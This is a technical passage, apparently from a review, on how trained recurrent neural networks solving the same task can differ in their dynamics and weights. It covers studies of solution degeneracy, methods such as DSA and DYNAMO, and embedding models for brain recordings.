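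A more general weakness of smooth maps is that they can match any two smooth flows with the same number of dimensions near states that are not fixed points. By a standard theorem, a suitable change of coordinates turns each flow into parallel lines there. If a network finishes its task while its state is still passing through such a region, a flexible enough map can match it to almost any other network in that region. Fixed points, loops and the routes between them limit which networks can match, so the sampled states need to include them.

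The methods can't all be ranked from strict to loose. For example, DYNAMO is probably stricter than DFORM in requiring state maps to be linear, but it is looser in not requiring them to have an inverse.

A researcher can show how the result depends on the type of map by fitting rotations first, then linear maps, then curved ones, and reporting the score at each stage, much as Chen and colleagues did for their two oscillators. A match found with rotations is stronger evidence than one that needs a heavily curved map. To give the scores a scale, the researcher can also compare the network with a relabelled copy of itself, which should match, and with a network of the same size built to solve the task differently, which should not.

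## Networks that solve one task by different dynamics

A comparison method is hard to judge without networks that solve the same task in different ways, and several of the tests described so far lacked them. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found tasks for which ordinary training produces such networks, even when the networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights.

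### Ten thousand two-neuron networks

Turner and colleagues' smallest example has two tanh neurons, four recurrent weights and no input. The network starts in the state (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. The loss depends only on its state at that time. They trained 10,000 of these networks and picked out three that reach the target differently. One settles at a stable fixed point near the target, another follows a limit cycle that passes near it, and the third passes through the target and then decays to zero.

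They also analysed a linear version in which the state h becomes Wh at each step and has to reach its target after two steps. Two solutions of my own show how much such networks can differ. The first is a rotating network, whose W has rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) and turns the state by 45 degrees at each step. The second is a decaying network, whose W has rows (0.32, −0.14) and (0.71, 1.08).

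| Step | Rotating network | Decaying network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.71) |
| 2 (the only step the loss scores) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (0, 1) | (−0.15, 0.62) |
| 50 | (0, 1) | (0.00, 0.01) |

The two networks are not conjugate, because every state of the rotating network returns to itself after eight steps, while zero is the only state of the decaying network that ever returns to itself.

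Recurrence splits the solutions into several disconnected branches, because the task constrains W² but training has to find W. The task fixes one column of W² and leaves the other free, so the acceptable values of W² form a plane. But W is a square root of W², and a 2 × 2 matrix may have no real square root, or two, or four. The starting weights largely determine which branch training reaches.

The nonlinear networks had both a continuous band and isolated regions of solutions. The dynamics changed type partway along the band, so two networks with almost the same weights and the same loss could have different attractors. With ReLU activations instead of tanh, no network developed a limit cycle, and in some the state grew without bound.

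### Three tasks about timing and comparison

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. They summarised every trained network as a small graph and counted how many kinds of graph appeared.

| Task | Input | Required output | Share of networks covered by the commonest graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed discrimination | Two pulses of different sizes, separated by a delay | Which pulse was larger | Eight graphs, 69% |
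| Interval discrimination | Two pulses that mark off two successive intervals of 10–30 steps | Which interval was longer | Four graphs, 88% |
| Interval reproduction | A Ready pulse, then a Set pulse 20–50 steps later | A Go pulse after the same interval again | Four graphs, 93% |

Turner and colleagues built their graphs, which they call reduced dynamics, from long runs of the networks. A map of fixed points would reveal little about these tasks, because the networks do much of their computation while their state is still changing.

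1. Start the network and let it run without input, well past the length of a trial, until its state repeats in a cycle or almost stops.
2. Go back to the points on this run where the task could deliver a pulse, deliver one, and follow the network again until it cycles or almost stops.
3. Join runs that converge. The test divides the distance between two states by their average speed, so states 0.1 apart that both move 0.2 per step are half a step apart. If two runs stay close enough by this measure, they count as one from there on.
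4. Simplify the graph by applying local rules to groups of up to four nodes, merging those that share an output and have the same past and future inputs.

In the finished graph, each node is a region of hidden states, and each arrow shows the effect of a pulse or the passage of time. A limit cycle can appear as a node with an arrow back to itself.

Unlike the fixed-point graphs for the 3-bit task, this graph includes the inputs and outputs. But it discards durations, so it can't show whether a Go pulse comes at the right moment. The number of graph types also depends on the threshold for joining runs and on the simplification rules. I therefore take "four graphs, 93%" as evidence that the solutions fall into a few groups, but not as strong evidence that there are exactly four.

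### Two ways to reproduce an interval

In the interval reproduction task, one network used a single path through its state space for both halves of the trial. After the Ready pulse, its state moved along this path, which ended in a Go pulse. The Set pulse shifted the state to another point on the path, from which reaching the end took as long as the interval just measured. In a second network, the state moved around a near-circle after the Ready pulse, and the Set pulse sent it to a separate region to time the response.

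Idealised versions of the two networks, with made-up numbers, show why they agree on the training intervals but differ outside that range. In the first, the Ready pulse starts a countdown from 60. After an interval of 20 steps the counter is at 40, and the Set pulse has to change it to 20. After 50 steps it is at 10 and has to change to 50. Replacing the counter's value r with 60 − r works for every interval in the training range. The second network is like a clock hand that goes round once every 80 steps. The Set pulse starts a separate timer for the number of steps shown by the hand's position.

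| Interval between Ready and Set | Countdown | Clock hand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | Go after 20 steps | Go after 20 steps |
| 50 steps | Go after 50 steps | Go after 50 steps |
| 70 steps | Go at step 60, before the Set pulse arrives | Go after 70 steps |
| 100 steps | Go at step 60, before the Set pulse arrives | Go after 20 steps |

The trained networks showed the same kinds of failure. When Turner and colleagues lengthened the interval, the single-path network produced its Go pulse before the Set pulse, and the other network turned out to have a limit cycle.

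Networks trained on delayed discrimination differed in a similar way. One stored the size of the first pulse at a nearly fixed point, with a different point for each size. Another used a different limit cycle for each size. The delay varied from trial to trial, so the second pulse could arrive at any phase of the cycle, but this network still answered correctly. Its output began to oscillate only when the pulses were larger and the delays longer than any in training.

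Turner and colleagues also tested whether they could identify a network's graph from its activity on the training inputs. They trained a classifier on features of that activity, such as the curvature of the state's path. The classifier did better than chance but confused two of the most common types of interval network, which behave alike during training intervals and differ only after the Go pulse.

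### Agreement with the finding of shared fixed points

These results appear to contradict the 2019 survey, in which networks of every architecture shared much the same fixed points. Turner and colleagues call the contradiction superficial and attribute it to the choice of tasks and to their use of unfamiliar inputs. When they trained networks on context-dependent integration, one of the 2019 tasks, every network formed an approximate line attractor. The networks still differed in degree, because the size of their errors on unusual inputs varied widely even when their training error was low.

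They conjecture that the 2019 tasks leave networks less freedom because the output must be informative at every step, whereas their own tasks require an informative output only at the end of a trial. I doubt that this is the whole explanation. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks in the usual way on MemoryPro, a task that requires remembering an angle and reporting it only after a delay, and all 40 stored the angle on a ring of nearly fixed points.

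The wider range of tests also matters. If two networks differ only after 70 steps, a study that stops at 50 will correctly find a shared mechanism for those 50 steps but miss the later difference.

### Phase codes and other ways to add

In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic*, Murray (2025) trained 90 networks to add three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and report whether the sum was divisible by 3. The numbers arrived as brief pulses at random times, and the loss covered only the last three steps of each trial.

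Some networks learned a phase code, which stores information in the timing of an oscillation. The state moves around a limit cycle, and each number shifts it forwards or backwards by a roughly constant amount, regardless of when the pulse arrives. In an ideal version, 1 shifts the state by a third of a turn and 2 by two thirds, so sums of 0, 3 and 6 all end at the same phase. In one such network, the final states of the trials formed three clusters, one for each remainder after division by 3.

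Other networks moved between stable points arranged in a hexagon, a grid or a line. One oscillated quickly and ended its trials in nine clusters instead of three.

Seven positions along the line can store every possible total without modular arithmetic, because three numbers of at most 2 add up to at most 6. The readout then only has to respond at 0, 3 and 6. A network of this kind would run out of positions if it had to add more numbers, whereas an ideal phase code would cycle through the same phases again. Testing the networks on longer sequences would show whether they differ in this way.

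Murray compared all the networks using DSA and plotted them by multidimensional scaling. The phase-code network lay in a distinct region of the map, with a variety of other solutions around it. This shows that DSA can separate networks trained on the same task, whereas nearly all the distances for the 3-bit task were close to zero. However, Murray identified the mechanisms by inspecting individual networks and didn't count how many used each one. The networks also differed in activation function, time constant and noise level, so not all the variety came from the random seed.

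Other oscillating networks can learn different mechanisms when only the random seed differs. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four frequency bands. The networks changed rhythm by activating different neurons, shifting the average level of activity or realigning the neurons' phases. The mechanism for a given switch varied between training runs.

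### Alternatives that ordinary training misses

A task may also permit solutions that repeated training never finds. Qian and Pehlevan searched for them by training a reference network in the usual way and then penalising a second network for resembling it:

loss = task error + λS.

Here S is the share of the reference network's activity that a linear map can predict from the new network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers removed the activity that drives the outputs before computing S, because that activity must be similar in two networks that perform the same task. They could then train a third network to differ from the first two.

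S measures how well the new network predicts the reference. If the penalty measured prediction in the other direction, the new network could keep a copy of the old solution and still lower the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity that the reference couldn't predict. Adding such activity doesn't lower S, because the copy would still predict the reference perfectly.

On context-dependent integration, all the ordinary networks learned the usual line attractors, whatever their random seed and the scale of their starting weights. The penalised networks used oscillations instead, and their DSA distances from the ordinary networks were far larger than the distances among the ordinary networks. On MemoryPro, the stored angles in a penalised network rotated through state space during the delay but kept their relative order, so the network could still read them out.

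Qian and Pehlevan tested these networks with more noise and different timing to check whether they were just using the standard solution in a different form. Under training conditions, the ordinary networks usually did better. But one penalised network was clearly more accurate than they were on MemoryPro when both the noise and the memory demand were high, and clearly less accurate when the memory demand was low. It therefore differed from the ordinary networks in behaviour as well as in the shape of its activity.

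Huang and colleagues found other dynamics that perform the 3-bit task by changing the weights of a network that already performed it. Their method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that barely affects the outputs, corrects any error this causes, and repeats. In one resulting network, the fixed points vanished and the state kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly along directions that don't affect the readout.

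They also steered the steps to make the network's geometry or dynamics as different as possible from the original. The resulting networks were closer to the original in weights than independently trained networks were, but much further from it in representational geometry. All had accuracy above 0.999. Outside normal conditions, a network steered to differ in geometry recovered less well from disturbances to its hidden state, and one steered to differ in dynamics gradually lost its memories during long delays.

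### What selects among memory solutions

Training settings can determine which mechanism appears. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, studied networks that had to stay silent for a set time and then respond. In some networks, activity moved slowly past a region of slow points, while in others it followed part of a limit cycle. Their outputs matched during the trial, but afterwards the first kind settled down and the second kind repeated the whole sequence.

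Higher learning rates and a short waiting period after the response both favoured limit cycles. In a simplified model, the highest learning rate at which slow points can form falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay lowers this limit by a factor of 16 to 32. One network formed slow points early in training and later replaced them with a limit cycle.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, ask which solution is best when a network has to limit its use of resources. In their basic task, the network receives one number z as a pulse and outputs it after a delay τ, and its output may take any value at other times. For a linear network, they compare solutions by weight size, total activity and sensitivity to noise.

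If small weights matter most, the best network stores the number in a single persistent mode, much like the integrator A. If low activity matters most, the best network passes the number along a chain of units that amplify it. The signal stays small for most of the delay and becomes large only near readout. Longer chains need less activity but larger weights.

Amplifying a faint signal also amplifies noise, and a short argument shows that the network can't avoid this trade-off. Let x(t) be the hidden state for z = 1, and let q(t) measure how much a small nudge to each unit at time t would change the output at the end of the delay. In a linear network without noise, the state at any moment during the delay fully determines the final output, so

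q(t)ᵀx(t) = 1

throughout. If the state has length 0.1, then q must have length at least 10. Let E_x and E_q be the squared lengths of x and q, each added up over the delay. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_x E_q ≥ τ².

E_q is proportional to the variance that noise adds to the output. With a delay of 10, the minimum E_q is 10 for a network with an activity cost of 10, and 100 for a network with an activity cost of 1.

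Nonlinear networks showed a similar pattern. With a strong penalty on weights, they stored one of two stimuli at a stable fixed point. When the penalty on activity was large enough relative to the penalty on weights, these fixed points disappeared. The networks then relied on brief, precisely timed changes in their state and became more sensitive to noise.

This helps explain why ordinary training often produces attractors. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find solutions with small weights, which for this task are solutions with a persistent mode. The analysis covers only memory of a single item, so it doesn't explain why interval networks vary as much as they do.

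In the linear networks that used activity most efficiently, the weights spanned many dimensions, but the activity appeared to occupy only a few. The weak activity early in the chain influenced the output most, yet PCA would discard it first.

Real brains may have this property. Qian and Pehlevan modelled a region of mouse motor cortex in which low-variance activity strongly affects the animal's choice. Networks trained with noise and moderate pressure to limit activity reproduced this effect best.

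### Networks that a map can merge

An embedding based only on activity during training inputs can place networks together that compute differently elsewhere. The two linear networks from the start of this section show how this could happen in DYNAMO. Use the rotating network as the meta-model and record only steps 0 to 2. The rotating network then needs no translation, so its state map is the identity. For the decaying network, take

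V(m) = m + (m₁ + m₂ − 1)k, with k = (−0.93, 0.02).

This map leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) where they are and moves (0.71, 0.71) to (0.32, 0.71), as required. The hidden-state loss is zero for both networks, their outputs at step 2 agree, and both can have the same θ. V is invertible and linear apart from a constant offset, so checking for an inverse wouldn't expose the false match. A longer recording would expose it, because by step 50 the decaying network is close to zero while the translated meta-model is still at (0, 1).

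More training states would make this trick harder, but they wouldn't help if they all came from the range where the networks agree. The interval networks that differ only after the Go pulse are a natural example. DSA has the same limitation when its recordings stop at the end of the trial.

DYNAMO needs no labels, so a researcher could easily add longer delays, missing pulses and disturbed hidden states to the runs that the meta-model imitates. Deciding which additions matter is harder. Almost any two separately trained networks will behave differently on strange enough inputs, and a map that includes all these differences may no longer group networks by how they perform the task. Kurtkaya and colleagues point out that connections in the brain can reorganise between the start and end of a trial. If this happens, a slow-point memory and a limit cycle that differ only after the trial may be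 impossible to tell apart in practice.

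## Variation in dynamics and in weights across 3,400 networks

Separately trained networks use very similar mechanisms on some tasks and several different ones on others. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks and training settings one at a time to find out what controls this variation. They measured "solution degeneracy", the variation among networks that perform a task equally well, in the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights. Harder tasks made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike.

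### Training to equal performance

Each of the 68 experiments trained 50 vanilla tanh networks from different random seeds, for a total of 3,400 networks. Each network had 128 units unless the experiment varied the size.

| Task | What the network has to do | How the task becomes harder | Error threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop memory | Hold the sign of the latest pulse on each channel | More channels | 0.001 |
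| Delayed discrimination | Compare two pulses 5–20 steps apart | More channels, a longer delay or an added objective | 0.01 |
| Sine-wave generation | Produce a wave at the frequency set by a constant input | More channels | 0.05 |
| Path integration | Track its position from its speed and direction | Three dimensions instead of two | 0.05 |

Training stopped three epochs after the mean squared error reached the threshold. By then the average error was below 2% of its starting value on every task. Across the 50 networks in each experiment, the standard deviation of the final error was 1% to 18% of the mean. This spread did not rise and fall with the degeneracy measures, so unequal training is unlikely to explain the results.

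### Three measures of variation

For behaviour, Huang and colleagues tested the networks on trials twice as long as those in training (for delayed discrimination, they doubled only the delay) and took the standard deviation of the errors. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs among 50 networks. For weights, they compared the recurrent matrices after the best reordering of units:

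d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖.

The distance used here is computed by reordering the rows and columns of a weight matrix in the same way. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in the first version of the study, allowed different orders for rows and columns, which can hide a real difference between networks. For example, a network whose two units each keep their own value has a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a network whose two units swap values at every step has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Reordering only the rows turns one matrix into the other, so the distance between these networks is 0 if the orders can differ and 2 if they must match.

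### Judging whether two networks differ

Two recordings of the same network give slightly different DSA operators, so the measured distance is above zero even when the dynamics are identical. To measure this noise, Huang and colleagues randomly split each network's recorded activity into two parts and computed the DSA distance between them. The 95% confidence interval for this null distance was 0.011–0.013 on the easiest flip-flop task and 0.057–0.102 on the easiest sine-wave task. The average distance between separately trained networks was about ten times the null distance.

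The differences between networks are therefore larger than sampling noise. This is only weak evidence that the networks run different algorithms, since DSA can also give a clearly nonzero distance between a system and a relabelled copy of itself.

The null distances were also smaller for the hardest version of every task than for the easiest, by about a quarter for sine waves and about half for path integration (using interval midpoints). A network doesn't become more similar to itself when its task gets harder, so harder tasks may shrink DSA distances in general, which could explain part of the main result. Dividing the distances between networks by the null distances would show how much of the trend remains.

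The null comparison for weights measured the distance between each network and a randomly reordered copy of itself, which was always zero. This confirms that the search can undo a pure reordering, but it doesn't test any other reparameterisation.

### Harder tasks

The four factors had these effects:

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour on longer trials |
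|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Stronger regularisation | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The result in the first row held on all four tasks when Huang and colleagues added channels or, for path integration, a third dimension. It also held on delayed discrimination when they lengthened the delay and when they required the networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. This added objective gave the networks extra line attractors. Delayed discrimination suited a test of memory because predicting its next correct output requires about 25 steps of past input, compared with one or two on the other tasks.

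The trends for dynamics and weights also appeared in GRUs that produced sine waves, and in vanilla networks that predicted a chaotic system with 16, 24 or 32 variables.

Part of the effect of adding channels could come from how variation is measured. A mean squared error normally averages over channels. If the channels' errors vary independently of one another across networks, averaging over four channels halves the standard deviation, even though the networks vary just as much on each channel.

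DSA has a different weakness here, because it doesn't separate a network's own dynamics from its inputs. In the flip-flop task, each channel's input changes with a probability of 0.3 per step, so with three channels at least one input changes on about two steps in three. Adding channels leaves the networks less time to run undisturbed, and their shared inputs could make their activity look more alike. But lengthening the delay or adding an objective also reduced the DSA distances, and neither requires extra input channels, so shared inputs can't explain the whole trend.

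### The contravariance principle

Huang and colleagues say their results for dynamics and behaviour support the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have less varied solutions. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. For instance, a network that can remember three bits can also remember two. The harder task can't have more solutions than the easier one, and it usually has fewer. Cao and Yamins call this a tautology, but they use it to advise neuroscientists to train their models on demanding tasks, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, because a network can tell two plain shapes apart in many ways that don't resemble the brain's.

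A smaller set of solutions can be more spread out than a larger one. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, but if only 0 and 1 are allowed, two different numbers are always 1 apart. The tautology therefore doesn't imply that average distances will fall. In the experiment, they fell for dynamics and rose for weights. Cao and Yamins defined the dispersion of solutions in terms of parameter settings, so the result for weights is hard to count as support for their original version.

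The principle also applies to every possible solution, while 50 random seeds sample only the ones that training reaches. The seeds may therefore agree partly because of the bias towards simple solutions that Qian and Pehlevan describe, as well as because of the demands of the task.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a more precise version for networks made of successive layers. If a linear map exactly matches two networks' activity in two adjacent layers, the individual units that the task uses must also match, apart from their order and, for ReLU units, their scale. The guaranteed share of matching units is the minimum number the task needs in that layer, divided by the layer's width. If a task needs six units in a layer of 128, the guarantee covers about 5% of them. The theorem doesn't apply directly to recurrent networks, but it shows how networks with many spare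 units could match in activity but differ in wiring.

### Strength of feature learning

Huang and colleagues suspected that harder tasks make the weights of trained networks differ more because they cause more feature learning, in which training reshapes a network's hidden activity to suit the task. A "lazy" network instead solves the task with the random features it started with, and its hidden activity hardly changes. They measured feature learning by how far the weights moved during training and by how much training changed the effect of small weight adjustments on the outputs. By both measures, feature learning was stronger on harder tasks.

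To vary feature learning directly, they divided the network's output by a number γ and multiplied the learning rate by γ. A large γ weakens the readout, so the starting features can't easily produce the right outputs and training has to change the hidden activity more.

As γ increased, the dynamics became more alike and the weights less alike, as they had on harder tasks. Huang and colleagues argue that this happens because lazy networks keep the peculiarities of their random initialisation, while networks with stronger feature learning converge on the features suited to the task.

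Behaviour changed in the opposite direction from dynamics. On three of the four tasks, networks with stronger feature learning made larger errors on longer trials, and those errors varied more. The researchers suggest that these networks overfitted the training trials. Some of the extra variation may also come from the errors being larger, because doubling every error doubles the standard deviation. The 2024 version of the study divided the standard deviation by the mean error, which avoids this problem.

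Harder tasks made the networks' behaviour more uniform, but stronger feature learning made it less uniform, so task difficulty must also affect behaviour through something other than feature learning.

### Why distances in weights can mislead

Much of the distance between two trained networks' weights was there before training. In a 128-unit network, each recurrent weight starts at a random value between −0.088 and 0.088, which puts two untrained networks about 9.2 apart before any reordering. If training then moves each network's weights a distance of 5 in unrelated directions, the networks end up about 11.6 apart. The distance grows with the amount of learning, even if both networks learn the same dynamics.

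Reordering units can remove some of this distance, but probably less on harder tasks. If each unit's role could be described by one number, its share in storing a single bit, sorting both networks' units by that number would align them well. With three bits, each unit has three such numbers, and sorting by one usually leaves the other two misaligned. Qian and Pehlevan note that a trained network's recurrent weights tend to have more dominant components when the task has more dimensions. Adding channels could therefore increase the distance that remains after reordering, even if every network stores its bits in the same way.

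In a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) offer another explanation. A harder task needs more weight dimensions to contain any solution, so each solution fills a smaller fraction of the space and lies further from the others. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Reordering also can't undo sign flips, which leave a tanh network's computation unchanged. If two units have recurrent weights (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9), flipping the second unit's sign changes the weights to (0.9, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.9). The distance between the two matrices is 1.41, and swapping the units does not reduce it. A 128-unit network has 2¹²⁸ possible sign patterns. Minimising the distance over signs as well as orders would remove this error.

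Some differences in weights have no effect on a network's activity. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, built two linear networks with different connections but the same hidden dynamics and outputs. The two networks remained indistinguishable when noise was added to their inputs. In a simpler case, if one unit of a network is always silent, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the activity.

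When Ger and Barak trained their two networks further, the networks learned along different paths, and only one went through a long plateau. Weights can therefore contain information about future learning that current dynamics do not. But when used to compare current computations, weight distances suggest that harder tasks lead to more varied solutions, while DSA distances from the same networks suggest the opposite.

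### Larger networks and regularisation

Wider networks usually learn more lazily, which would mix up the effects of size and feature learning. Huang and colleagues therefore scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning roughly constant as the width changed. Under this scaling, all three kinds of variation fell as networks grew from 64 to 256 units. On the 3-bit task, the trend also held for dynamics and weights across a finer series of 12 sizes between 32 and 512 units.

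With ordinary scaling, the trend for dynamics reversed on the flip-flop task, where the widest networks learned lazily. Using larger networks may therefore make dynamics less consistent unless the training settings are scaled too.

The result for weights is harder to interpret because the researchers divided each distance by the number of recurrent weights when they compared networks of different sizes. That number grows with the square of the width, but the distance between two untrained networks grows only with the square root of the width. Even before training, then, the divided distance falls by a factor of eight between 64 and 256 units, or by a factor of two if the comparison uses the stored weights, which the network divides by its width. Dividing by the distance between untrained networks of the same size would be a fairer test.

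The width result also conflicts with Cao and Yamins's suggestion that shrinking a network is another way to constrain its solutions, but they had in mind networks barely large enough for the task. Six units can be enough for the 3-bit task, so even a 32-unit network may have many more than it needs.

To regularise the networks, Huang and colleagues added one of two penalties to the training loss. The first penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. The second penalises the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values, which leaves it with a few dominant components. Both penalties reduced variation in dynamics, weights and behaviour on all four tasks. The researchers attribute this to the penalties removing features the task doesn't need. The weights would move closer together anyway, because halving all the weights in two networks also halves the distance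 between the two sets. This doesn't apply to the dynamics, so the reduction there is more informative.

### How far the findings extend

The conclusion that dynamics converge depends heavily on DSA. Average SVCCA distances between the same networks did not change consistently with the four factors. Huang and colleagues consider this unsurprising because SVCCA compares geometry rather than dynamics, and that difference is a good reason to prefer DSA for this question. But the study included no networks with known mechanisms against which to check DSA where the two measures disagreed.

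Huang and colleagues kept DSA's settings fixed within each task, so trends within a task are meaningful, but distances can't be compared across tasks.

An average distance also can't show whether networks fall into distinct groups. If 50 networks form two tight groups of 25 that lie 1 apart, the average over all pairs is about 0.51. A single group of networks all about 0.51 apart has the same average. This matters most for delayed discrimination, where Turner and colleagues found both fixed-point and limit-cycle memories. A harder version of the task might lower the average by eliminating one mechanism or by making the networks within each group more alike. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work.

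Nearly all the evidence comes from small vanilla networks without noise in their hidden units. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) show that such noise can strongly reduce the number of equally good solutions in linear networks and change how the input, recurrent and readout weights align. Brains are noisy, so variation among noiseless networks may be a poor guide to variation among animals.

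## Later embeddings of brain recordings, recurrent weights and language models

Neuroscientists can study how animals differ by embedding each brain recording as a vector, much as DYNAMO does for trained networks. Recordings are harder to compare than networks because electrodes pick up only a fraction of the neurons, and usually different ones in each session. Other systems embed recurrent networks or language models. These systems differ in their inputs, what they are meant to reproduce, and whether a researcher can turn the vector back into a working model.

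### A shared model adjusted for each recording

Vermani and colleagues assume that recordings made during similar tasks come from related dynamical systems. Their meta-dynamical state-space model therefore describes each recording by a shared model plus an adjustment.

1. For each session, a small network converts the activity of the recorded neurons, however many there are, into a list of fixed length.
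2. An encoder that all sessions share reads these lists and estimates the session's embedding e.
3. A hypernetwork turns e into a change in a weight matrix W of the shared model.
4. The adjusted model predicts how a hidden state moves, and a linear map for each session translates that state into the activity of the session's neurons.

The adjusted matrix is W + u(e)v(e)ᵀ, where u(e) and v(e) are narrow matrices. If W is 100 × 100, an unrestricted change has 10,000 adjustable numbers, but a rank-one change has 200. This restriction keeps most of the dynamics common to all sessions.

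DYNAMO finds each embedding by gradient descent, whereas the encoder here estimates it directly from the recording. The encoder also gives a range of plausible embeddings, and training draws samples from that range. Every sample has to predict the recording well, which encourages nearby embeddings to produce similar dynamics in a way that DYNAMO's loss does not.

One simulated test used the Duffing system, which without noise follows

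ż₁ = z₂,  ż₂ = a z₂ − z₁(b + 0.1z₁²),

where a dot means a rate of change. A fixed point needs z₂ = 0 and z₁(b + 0.1z₁²) = 0. If b is 10, the only solution is z₁ = 0. If b is −10, there are three, at −10, 0 and 10, so the two systems are not conjugate. The 31 simulated systems described earlier included 20 Duffing systems, and with two numbers per embedding the model reproduced their different regimes well. The same success shows a limit of the map. Near b = 0, a tiny step in e can create two new fixed points, so a short distance between embeddings doesn't show that two recordings have the same fixed points.

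Sharing a model across systems helped most when data were scarce. With a single trial from a new system, the shared model with embeddings reached an r² of 0.69 on 30-step forecasts, compared with 0.47 for a model trained on that trial alone. A shared model without embeddings scored −0.31, which is worse than always predicting the average. With eight trials, the model trained from scratch matched the shared model with embeddings. With 16, it scored lower again, at 0.79 against 0.87, though these averages cover only three new systems.

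The monkey data came from 44 recording sessions in motor areas of the brain. In 40 of them, two monkeys reached from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. In the other four, two different monkeys reached for targets in a maze. The embeddings separated the sessions by task and by animal, but no animal performed both tasks, and the tasks used different equipment. The separation by task may therefore reflect differences between the animals or the laboratories.

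When Vermani and colleagues trained the model on only four sessions, the embeddings clustered clearly by task and animal, but the model did poorly on new sessions with few trials. Embeddings can therefore cluster before the model has learned dynamics that transfer between recordings, which is another reason for caution about clusters. When trained on all 44 sessions, the model forecast new sessions better than the alternatives did, especially when it had few trials to adapt to. On the training sessions, models fitted to one session at a time still forecast best.

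Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, propose extending such models across brain areas, animals and species. They want a family of models that separates shared principles from meaningful individual differences and from noise. The monkey results show how hard that separation is when each animal performs only one task.

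### JEDI and the weights behind a recording

Jamkhandi and colleagues wanted the model's units to correspond to the recorded neurons, so JEDI's hypernetwork turns each trial's 16-number embedding into the recurrent weights of a network with one unit per neuron. The standard version limits the rank of the weight matrix, usually to five in the simulated tests.

The first test used recordings from a chaotic 200-unit network that received waves, ramps, steps and other inputs. A classifier could identify the type of input almost perfectly from JEDI's embeddings. The average embedding for sine waves also gave good predictions for cosine waves, so the embeddings captured similarity between input types as well as the types themselves.

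However, the simulated network had the same recurrent weights in every trial, and only its inputs changed. The networks that JEDI generates receive no inputs, so JEDI has to represent each input as a different set of recurrent weights. In another test, the inputs were sine waves at ten frequencies. As the frequency rose, the eigenvalues of JEDI's weights spread further along the imaginary axis, which means faster rotation. Jamkhandi and colleagues present this as recovering the spectrum of the dynamics. The eigenvalues describe the activity but not the original network's connections, which were the same at every frequency. InputDSA avoids this confusion by treating the inputs separately.

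MemoryPro, the task of remembering an angle, suits JEDI better because its inputs stay constant within each phase of a trial. JEDI fitted 2,880 stretches of activity from a trained network with an R² of 0.94, and the fixed points of its generated networks formed an approximate ring, like those of the original. But each stretch had its own generated weights, so the ring might come from 36 networks with one stable point each. Only a single network that can store all 36 angles would have the original's memory. Running one generated network from the states that represent other angles would show whether it can hold them too.

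In recordings of 117 neurons from a reaching monkey, JEDI's eigenvalues moved closer to the edge of stability when the animal went from preparing a movement to making it. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small disturbances grow on average, also rose towards zero. This pattern depends partly on the limit on rank. Without that limit, the eigenvalues formed a shapeless cloud, even though JEDI could reproduce simulated activity well with or without it. A good fit therefore doesn't determine the eigenvalues, and for a real brain nobody knows the correct rank in advance.

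Both methods produce models that can run. Vermani and colleagues' model forecasts neural activity, which they can use to predict hand movements. JEDI's networks generate neural activity but have no task inputs or readout. Unlike DYNAMO's meta-model, which can classify a new review, they can't perform the task with a new stimulus.

### Reading a network's weights or probing it

Researchers have access to every weight in an artificial network, so an encoder can read the weights directly. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) compared this approach with probing, in which the encoder sends inputs to the network and receives only its outputs.

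Whichever approach it used, the encoder summarised each network in 16 numbers. A second network, the emulator, received these numbers at the start of a sequence and had to reproduce the original network's outputs. Training adjusted the encoder and emulator together. Unlike DYNAMO, this system can embed a new network without a further search, because the trained encoder computes these numbers.

Herrmann and colleagues built two collections of 1,000 LSTMs and saved nine snapshots of each network during training. The networks in one collection classified handwritten digits, and each had learned from digits rotated by a different angle. Each network in the other collection generated strings from one of 216 artificial languages. Each string was a run of a's, then b's, c's and d's, and the language set how many more or fewer b's, c's and d's it had than a's.

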